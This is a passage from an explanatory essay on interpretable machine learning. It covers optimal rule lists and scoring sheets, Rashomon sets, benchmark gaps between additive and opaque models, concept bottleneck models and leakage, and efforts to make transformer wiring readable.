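If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is only worth adding if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms add one rule at a time, choosing whichever looks best at each step, and Rudin notes that they may end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. If such a model predicts badly, we can't tell whether rule lists don't suit the data or the algorithm failed to find a good one.

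CORELS avoids this ambiguity by proving that no list built from its candidate conditions is better than the one it returns. It cannot check every list individually, so it rules out many at once. Suppose it has found a complete list with a score of 0.36, where the score is the error rate plus 0.01 per rule and lower is better. If the first four rules of another list already misclassify 33% of all cases, every list that begins with those rules has a score of at least 0.33 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.37, so the algorithm can skip them all. With several such shortcuts, the search took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

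The three rules had about the same true and false positive rates as COMPAS, the commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about opaque machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted recidivism about equally well for many types of crime.

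Long questionnaires also cause mistakes that benchmarks do not measure. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each answer incorrectly, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. The larger model may therefore be less accurate in a courthouse than on clean data.

### Choosing the points on a scoring sheet

For scoring sheets like the one for seizures, RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points bⱼ between −10 and 10 to minimise

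(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of nonzero bⱼ).

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. The first term is the usual logistic regression loss, which is large for confident wrong predictions. The second term adds a penalty for each item on the sheet.

Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the coefficients would be easier, but this can discard useful information. Three coefficients of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they multiply a patient's odds by 3.3. Trying every combination is impractical, since 20 variables with 21 possible values each allow about 3 × 10²⁶ sheets. RiskSLIM uses integer optimisation to find the best sheet, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of variables. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to construct such a sheet by hand.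 Transparent models can therefore take more work to build than opaque ones, even if they predict equally well.

### Credit scores and power cables

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to train an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain that model. One team, which included Rudin, submitted a transparent additive model instead. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with about 73% for the best opaque model, and it won FICO's Recognition Prize. The entrants' opaque models were therefore no more accurate than the additive model, though a lead of less than one point does not show that the additive model was better.

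Rudin also argues that transparency can raise accuracy over the course of a project. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data, then correcting those mistakes. This is one project, and people can find such mistakes in other ways. For example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque diabetes model revealed a misleading pattern. But nearly all benchmarks compare models on fixed datasets, so they don't measure this possible benefit.

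### Why there may be a good simple model

Breiman's 2001 essay also contains an idea that Rudin uses against his conclusion. He noticed that most datasets allow many different models of about equal accuracy, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

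R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

F is the class of models being considered, L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the best model in F, and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 20% of training cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong in at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to this set.

Suppose that F contains N simple models, scattered through it at random. If a share r of all models in F is good, the chance that none of the simple ones is good is about (1 − r)^N. With N = 500 and r = 1%, that chance is 0.7%, so F almost certainly contains a good simple model. With r = 0.01%, the chance that none is good rises to 95%.

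Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, so they give a second version of the argument with two other assumptions. The first is that the loss changes smoothly, so that models with similar predictions have similar errors. The second is that every model in the complex class has a simple one close to it. A large enough Rashomon set then has to include a simple model.

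The argument depends mainly on the covering assumption, which can fail. In the example with three switches, no additive model is close to the correct rule, however many complex models get it right. If the Rashomon set is small, the argument gives no guarantee either way. No one can measure the set that matters most, the models that do well on future cases. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, which is why algorithms like CORELS are needed.

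The choice of θ also matters a lot. Even with a tolerance of one percentage point, a bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year would accept up to 1,000 additional mistakes.

Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms on the data as an easy test. If they perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a transparent model is more likely to succeed. They also fitted models of increasing complexity to 52 datasets. In all 52, the error first fell while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same, then the error levelled off while the ratio shrank. They found that the complexity at which the error levels off is often a good choice.

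A large Rashomon set also limits what one can learn from a transparent model. Two equally accurate models may use different variables and make different predictions for the same applicant. Reading one shows exactly how that model makes its predictions, but not which variables cause people to default.

### Why noise helps simple models

Whether someone will be arrested within two years depends partly on events that no database contains, such as whether they find a job. Outcomes like this are noisy, and noise narrows the gap between the error rates of good and mediocre models. If a random share ρ of the outcomes is flipped, a model's expected error rate changes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ = 20%, error rates of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best.

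*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another route, through the choices of the person training the model.

1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from sample to sample.
2. Performance on the training data therefore becomes a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, which does better on new cases.
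4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best one.

For the third step, they added noise to four real datasets and used held-out data to choose the depth of a decision tree. The best depth fell as noise increased. For the fourth, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratio fell as the trees or linear models became more complex. They also flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments.

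The fourth step is less helpful than it looks, because it compares each model only with the best in its own class. If every model in a simple class is mediocre, the Rashomon ratio is high even though the class contains no good model. The claim that simple models are competitive depends on the third step, which shows only that the best tree gets smaller as noise increases. That tree may still be too large to read, and a boosted ensemble may still predict better.

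More data also weakens the effect. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use for the second step, the main term is proportional to σ/√n, where σ measures how much the errors vary and n is the number of training cases, so four times as much data offsets a doubling of σ. One would therefore expect opaque models to gain an advantage on large datasets.

### How large is the gap?

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early survey by the statistician David Hand, which found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining 10% can still matter. Suppose predictive power means improvement over blind guessing, guessing is right half the time, and a complex model is right 90% of the time. A simple model with 90% of the complex model's predictive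 power is then right 86% of the time, so it makes 40% more mistakes.

Additive models do better than this. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared a random forest and boosted trees with nine algorithms for fitting additive models, on ten datasets of 500 to 250,000 cases from fields such as healthcare and finance. The boosted trees and two versions of the EBM had the best average results, and the four best kinds of additive model differed by less than 0.2% in AUC. But the boosted trees were only three levels deep, so deeper ones might have done better on some of the datasets.

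Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning them all in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This supports Rudin's view that a trade-off isn't necessary, but opaque models could still have a small advantage on average.

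The largest comparison with neural networks is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more variables, as expected from the argument about noise, although their advantage narrowed over time. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that boosted trees, which are also opaque, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data.

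*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It ranks the EBM against boosted trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on a great many tables. A tabular foundation model takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Erickson and colleagues kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. They discarded the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task.

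The four best models on the full benchmark were all opaque. Two were neural networks (TabM and RealMLP) and two were boosted trees (LightGBM and CatBoost). On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 variables, the foundation model TabPFNv2 was ahead by a large margin. Additive models had seemed safest on small datasets, and they may still match an ordinary neural network there, but the best opaque model for such data is now TabPFNv2.

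The ranking does not show how much accuracy an EBM user gives up. TabArena uses Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. A model that loses on ten datasets out of 11 gets about the same rating whether it loses by 0.1 or 10 percentage points. Elo is useful for choosing the most accurate model, but a hospital deciding whether transparency is worth the lost accuracy needs to know the size of the difference on its own data.

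The top three models also relied on ensembling, which combines several versions of a model with different settings. Without it, all three would have ranked below CatBoost. Ensembling makes most models harder to read, but not additive models, because averaging the log-odds of several additive models gives another additive model whose curves are the averages of the original curves.

Predictive performance also varies among transparent models. In *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome. EBMs consistently performed well on numerical outcomes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, also did well when the relationship was not linear. On yes/no outcomes, most methods performed similarly, but optimal decision trees were very sensitive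 to imbalance between the two classes. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot show how these methods compare with them.

These results suggest that on small and medium-sized tables a good additive model is often within about one percentage point of boosted trees, and sometimes ahead. The gap is likely to be larger on tables with many cases, many variables or strong interactions among three or more variables. The evidence for very short models, such as three-rule lists, is narrower and comes mainly from noisy outcomes like rearrest. EBMs have predicted about as well as opaque models on more datasets, but they are harder to read than a rule list. These results don't carry over to text, which has no ready-made columns, so any loss in predictive performance from using a transparent model has to be measured separately there.

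*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends measuring the performance gap separately for each problem. The analyst starts with a linear model or a small tree, then tries an additive model, and only then an opaque one, comparing performance at each step. In the FICO competition, an additive model predicted loan defaults as well as boosted trees did, so a lender would lose no accuracy by using it.

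## What is lost when a prediction must pass through named concepts?

An X-ray has no named features for a transparent model to use, so a concept bottleneck model creates them. A neural network first estimates quantities that people have named, such as the size of a bone spur, and a second model predicts the answer from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. A reader can check the estimates and, if the second model is simple, see how the answer follows from them, but the network that produces the estimates stays opaque.

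### Two models in a row

Write x for the input, c for the concept values that annotators recorded and y for the correct label. A network g turns x into estimates ĉ = g(x), and a second model f turns these into a prediction f(ĉ). One loss, L_C, measures how far the estimates are from the recorded concepts. Another, L_Y, measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair:

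- Independent training fits g to the recorded concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the recorded concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adjust to g's usual errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C. With a small λ, training can bend the meaning of a concept if that improves the final prediction.

Suppose f grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3, with these made-up weights:

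grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.4 × bone hardening.

For one X-ray, g estimates 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0.5 for hardening, so the grade is 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.9. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the spur estimate from 2 to 0, and the grade falls to 0.9. She learns from this how the model's prediction depends on spurs, but not what removing a real spur would do for a patient.

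### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour. The knee figures are root mean square errors, roughly the typical size of a mistake on the 0-to-3 scale.

| Model | Knee grade, error | Bird species, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
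| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. But this task is close to a best case, because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. The study that supplied the X-rays had also assessed most of the features only in people who reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A nonzero value for bone spurs therefore implied that the patient had arthritis in at least one knee.

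On birds, the bottleneck made predictions less accurate. The fairest comparison is with the network in the last row, which learned from the same annotations but did not have to pass its prediction through them. The joint bottleneck made 23% more mistakes than that network.

The concept bottleneck helped when the training data were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting it.

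One could also train an ordinary network and look for the concepts in it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal activations. The probes got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. If the relevant concepts are known in advance, it seems better to train on them.

### What a correction is worth

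To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the estimated concepts with their recorded values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. Even that result is optimistic, because the researchers had used majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, and their simulated expert never made mistakes.

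The training method affects how well corrections work. The independent knee model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from recorded values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, since its concepts no longer matched their names. Replacing the small neural network used for f with a linear model, which is easier to read, also made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

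### When the list leaves something out

A model that predicts only from concept values must give the same answer for any two inputs that share those values. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used a face-recognition task with 256 classes and only six yes/no concepts. Six such concepts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a model that predicts from the yes/no values alone can predict at most 64 of the 256 classes, even if it gets every concept right.

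Their remedy gives f a vector for each concept instead of a single number. The network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If p is 0.1 and an expert knows the concept is present, she sets p to 1, and f receives only c⁺. The training program makes such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models are at least as accurate as ordinary networks and improve more with corrections than standard bottlenecks do.

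However, the guarantee is weaker because the reader sees p, while f receives a whole vector that depends on the image. Two birds with "black wings: yes" can produce different vectors, even after an expert has confirmed the "yes" for both. To check that the vectors match their labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues group similar vectors and measure whether the images in each group agree on the concept. This check can't detect extra information in the vectors, because that information would only split a consistent group into smaller consistent groups.

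Another remedy is a side channel, which sends the predictor f some unlabelled numbers from the image along with the concepts. This can restore the lost accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such hybrids respond much less well to corrections. If the radiologist sets "bone spurs" to 0, the side channel may still pass information about the spur to f. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, but say they gain capability by letting the explanation match the computation less closely.

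### Converting a trained network

Annotating every training image with concepts takes a lot of work. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts from a trained network and needs only a small separate set of images labelled with concepts. For the concept "stripes", it takes 50 pairs of images with and without stripes and finds the direction in the network's embedding space that best separates them. An image's position along that direction is its stripes score. A sparse linear model then predicts the image's label from all the concept scores.

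If the concept bottleneck loses too much accuracy, it is frozen and a residual is added. The residual is a second linear model that uses the full embedding to correct the bottleneck's errors. The first three rows of the table give accuracy, and the last two give AUC.

| Task | Original network | Bottleneck | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
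| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the plain bottleneck comparable to the original model on every task except the 100-class one. This is generous, because the bottleneck makes twice as many mistakes as the original on the 10-class task. The first skin-lesion result is more impressive, because the bottleneck used only eight concepts that dermatologists recognise.

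The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting the whole opaque embedding influence the answer, so the concept scores no longer fully explain a prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changes predictions that were wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested residuals on four datasets where plain post-hoc bottlenecks had responded poorly to corrections. Accuracy rose only slightly, and corrections still worked less well than in an opaque network fine-tuned to respond to them.

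### Letting a language model write the list

The concepts can also come from text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took words related to each class from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They turned these words into directions with CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. This raised accuracy on the 100-class task from 52.0% to 60.0% without any labelled concept images. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that can indicate melanoma.

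Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, argue that any fixed list will miss something. Whether a patient smokes and whether a patient has quit smoking are different questions, and either might predict a return to hospital. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of perhaps five questions and revises it repeatedly:

1. It drops one question.
2. A language model proposes replacements after receiving information from part of the data.
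3. The language model answers the new questions for every case.
4. The program compares a replacement with the old question on the rest of the data. In the simplest version, it always accepts a replacement that makes those data more likely, and accepts one that makes them half as likely with a probability of 50%.

Occasionally accepting a worse question keeps the search from getting stuck. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure finds the best questions as the data grow, even if the language model's proposals are poor. They report better predictions than other interpretable methods and, in some settings, than opaque models. The final prediction combines several lists, so a reader has more than five questions to read. An opaque model answers the questions, as with the question-based text embeddings.

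### What else a score may contain

Suppose a company trains a concept bottleneck to rank job applicants, using hiring records that favoured men. One of the concepts is "plays sports", and the network produces these made-up scores:

| | Plays sports | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Women | 0.7 | 0.1 |

All the scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. But men score 0.2 higher than women in both columns, and among applicants who play sports, a cut-off of 0.8 separates men from women perfectly. The model can therefore favour men while its explanation includes only sports. Researchers call this leakage. It can also distort corrections. If someone changes a woman's sports score from 0.7 to 1 to confirm that she plays, her ranking may rise because the model associates very high scores with men.

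*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar case in an image classifier. The model was more confident in the correct class, "male", because its score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team. Feng and colleagues give a subtler example of leakage. For a bird without a grey breast, a person would score "grey breast" as 0, but a network might output 0.2 because the bird has a grey head, which gives the next model an extra clue about the species.

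*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces the problem to such graded scores. It credits *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used Koh's knee and bird data, with showing leakage under joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues later showed it under sequential training too, so leakage can occur even when the label does not influence how the network learns the concepts.

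A common test for leakage gives f only concepts that are irrelevant to the label. If f still beats guessing, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends this test to the whole list by ranking the concepts by how strongly their recorded values correlate with the label. It then takes the weakest few and trains one simple classifier on their recorded values and another on the model's scores for them. If the first has an F1 score of 0.55 and the second 0.80, the difference of 0.25 measures the leakage.

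In Koh's bird results, switching from sequential to joint training reduced the error on species from 24.3% to 19.9%, but the error on attributes only from 3.4% to 3.1%. Better attribute estimates probably explain only part of the improvement on species.

Other measures separate extra information about the label from extra information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a high leakage score is ambiguous, because an incomplete concept list and an f that is too simple for the task both lower accuracy and increase leakage. The developer can't tell from the score whether to add concepts or change f.

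The most direct fix is to round the scores to 0 or 1 and train the two models independently. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy, and describes a compromise by Havasi and colleagues. They keep the concepts at yes or no, let the estimate of each concept depend on the others, and add a separate yes/no side channel for information the concepts don't capture, so that this information is at least not mislabeled as a concept.

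### Concept bottlenecks for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models under the name CB-LLM. Sun and colleagues build CB-LLMs by converting finished models.

ChatGPT first generates concepts that fit each class of a text classifier, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. A correction step then sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A pretrained language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from them. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the language model.

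| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |

The correction closes almost the entire gap, but only by building the review's sentiment label into the concept scores. If a negative review praises the lobster, the training target for "amazing flavours" is zero, because ChatGPT listed that concept under positive reviews. The score therefore partly measures whether the whole review is positive, which is a form of leakage. The uncorrected results are probably a better guide to what the concepts alone can predict.

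Human raters gave the match between a concept and its highest-scoring texts an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for an earlier approach. Like the word intrusion test, this rating covers only the top of the ranking, so it would not reveal such leakage.

The named concepts do make the classifier easy to edit. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced", the classifier's predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews complained about prices.

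Generating text is harder, because knowing that an article is about sport doesn't determine whether the next word is "the" or "goal". Sun and colleagues therefore give Llama 3 8B, an open language model, an unlabelled layer next to the concept layer. To keep this layer from replacing the concepts, they train a linear classifier to recover the concept from the layer's output, and train the layer so that the classifier assigns every concept the same probability.

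Steering is tested by setting one concept to a high value and checking whether the generated text matches it. Fluency is measured by perplexity under a separate language model, where lower is better. A perplexity of 13 is equivalent to choosing among 13 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Measure | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success without the adversarial classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
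| Steering success with it | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues describe the perplexities as similar because broken text can reach about 500, but perplexity on Yelp doubled. The transparency is also narrow, because the models have only two to 14 concepts and nearly all the information about the next word must therefore come through the unlabelled layer. The linear classifier failed to find information about the concepts in that layer, but a nonlinear one might still find it.

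### Concepts that get their names afterwards

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, do not start with a list of concepts. They attach small modules to several layers of a transformer. Each module turns the layer's vectors into a set of concept values, multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, and averages the results over the text. The final classifier receives only these averages. Training penalizes using many concepts at once and learning duplicate concepts. Afterwards, language models propose a name for each concept from the phrases that activate it most.

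| Task | Ordinary model | Concept model | Concepts added to a finished, frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions (F1, averaged over labels) | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.509 |
| Toxic comments (F1) | 0.716 | 0.708 | – |
| News topics (accuracy) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Missing verb (accuracy) | 52.7% | 50.8% | – |

The loss on emotions comes mainly from rare emotions. The frozen version avoids most of it, but its network had already learned to classify emotions, so the concepts may partly just reflect a classification the network has already made. In the last task, the model predicts a missing verb from its entire vocabulary. Accuracy rose slightly on auxiliaries such as "is", from 64.3% to 65.6%, but fell on other verbs from 43.4% to 38.8%.

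To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues deleted the ten that most supported an emotion. The emotion's predicted probability fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points when they deleted ten random concepts. The drop was larger, at 37 points, for the same modules trained without the concept penalties. The researchers point out that the test shows the classifier relies on these values but does not show that the values have a clear meaning.

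The toxicity model's score also changed when one identity term replaced another in a comment, as one would expect if its concepts carried information about identity. To reduce this effect, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a small set of multipliers that scale the concept values, leaving the rest of the network frozen. The average change in the score fell by almost half, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698. Nobody had to work out which concepts carried the identity information, because the multipliers were learned automatically.

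## Can a language model be trained with wiring simple enough to read?

A concept bottleneck names the units in one layer of a network and leaves the rest of the wiring unchanged. Some researchers have tried to simplify the wiring itself so that a person can follow individual neurons and connections. The main obstacle is that a single neuron can have several unrelated meanings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

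### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks, which squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then try to recover x. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the formula:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose h holds only two numbers but must store three features. With b set to zero, W can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others.

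| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only "city name" is present, h is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If "city name" and "date" are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87), and the network recovers each at half strength. Researchers call this error "interference". It is rare if the features are rare. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of tokens, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of tokens. Without superposition, the network would have to drop one feature and would be wrong about it in 1% of tokens.

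Superposition makes the wiring hard to read because the first number, and anything a later neuron reads from it, depends on all three features. A neuron that should respond only to dates has to combine both numbers, and neither of its weights means much without the other. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from hundreds or thousands of such numbers.

### Softmax linear units and Transformer Programs

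Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. SoLU therefore leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which favours features that use a single neuron.

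On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance. But LayerNorm also enlarges the vectors that SoLU has shrunk, so Elhage and colleagues suspect it brings back some superposition.

Evaluators measured interpretability by spending a minute or two per neuron looking at passages where it fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of such neurons from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the test, because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires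 weakly.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricted the transformer much more severely, so that software can translate the trained model into an equivalent Python program. The residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables, each in its own slot. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table determines which key matches each query, and the head copies the value from the nearest match into a new slot.

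One of their models learned to complete sequences such as "a 3 b 1 a". Its first head copies the preceding token to each position, so the position of "3" also holds an "a". From the final "a", the second head attends to the nearest position whose copied token is "a", which is the position of the 3.

The choice of which variable to read is all-or-nothing, so gradient descent cannot adjust it in small steps. Training therefore starts with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each mixture to a single option. Friedman and colleagues report that the resulting models perform about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting, checking brackets and finding names in text.

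*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) found that accuracy can fall during this sharpening, and it found inputs on which programs with perfect test scores fail. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but could not answer "7" because 7 was not among its possible outputs. Readable code makes such a bug easier to find.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

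Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the standard transformer design and limited only the number of connections. (This OpenAI team is separate from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who wrote the survey of intrinsic interpretability.) They trained models on Python code as follows:

1. An ordinary training step adjusts all the weights.
2. The program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has a million weights and the target is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 survive.
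3. The target starts at "keep everything" and tightens over the first half of training.

A weight that is zero can become nonzero again if a later training step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also have one dense component, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token, which people can read directly. The sparse weights therefore don't need to store these frequencies.

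Sparse weights should discourage superposition because a neuron needs 50 connections to read a concept spread over 50 channels of the residual stream, but only one if the concept has its own channel.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to decide whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

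They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Every node in the network gets an on/off switch. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training sets the switches to minimise

(loss on the task) + k × (number of nodes left on),

where k is the price of a node. A switch jumps from 0 to 1, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place to decide which way to move it. When a node is off, its output stays fixed at its average over the training data. This is mean ablation, and it removes whatever the node would have conveyed about the current input.

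Gao and colleagues usually required a loss of 0.15, which a model gets if it always gives the correct token a probability of 86%. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the model depended on them.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections (edges), and works in three steps:

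1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last position is always the same positive number, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

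The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could matter for other text, so Gao and colleagues also looked at the circuit's nodes over the whole training distribution. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They had picked that node for its clarity, and other nodes had less consistent meanings.

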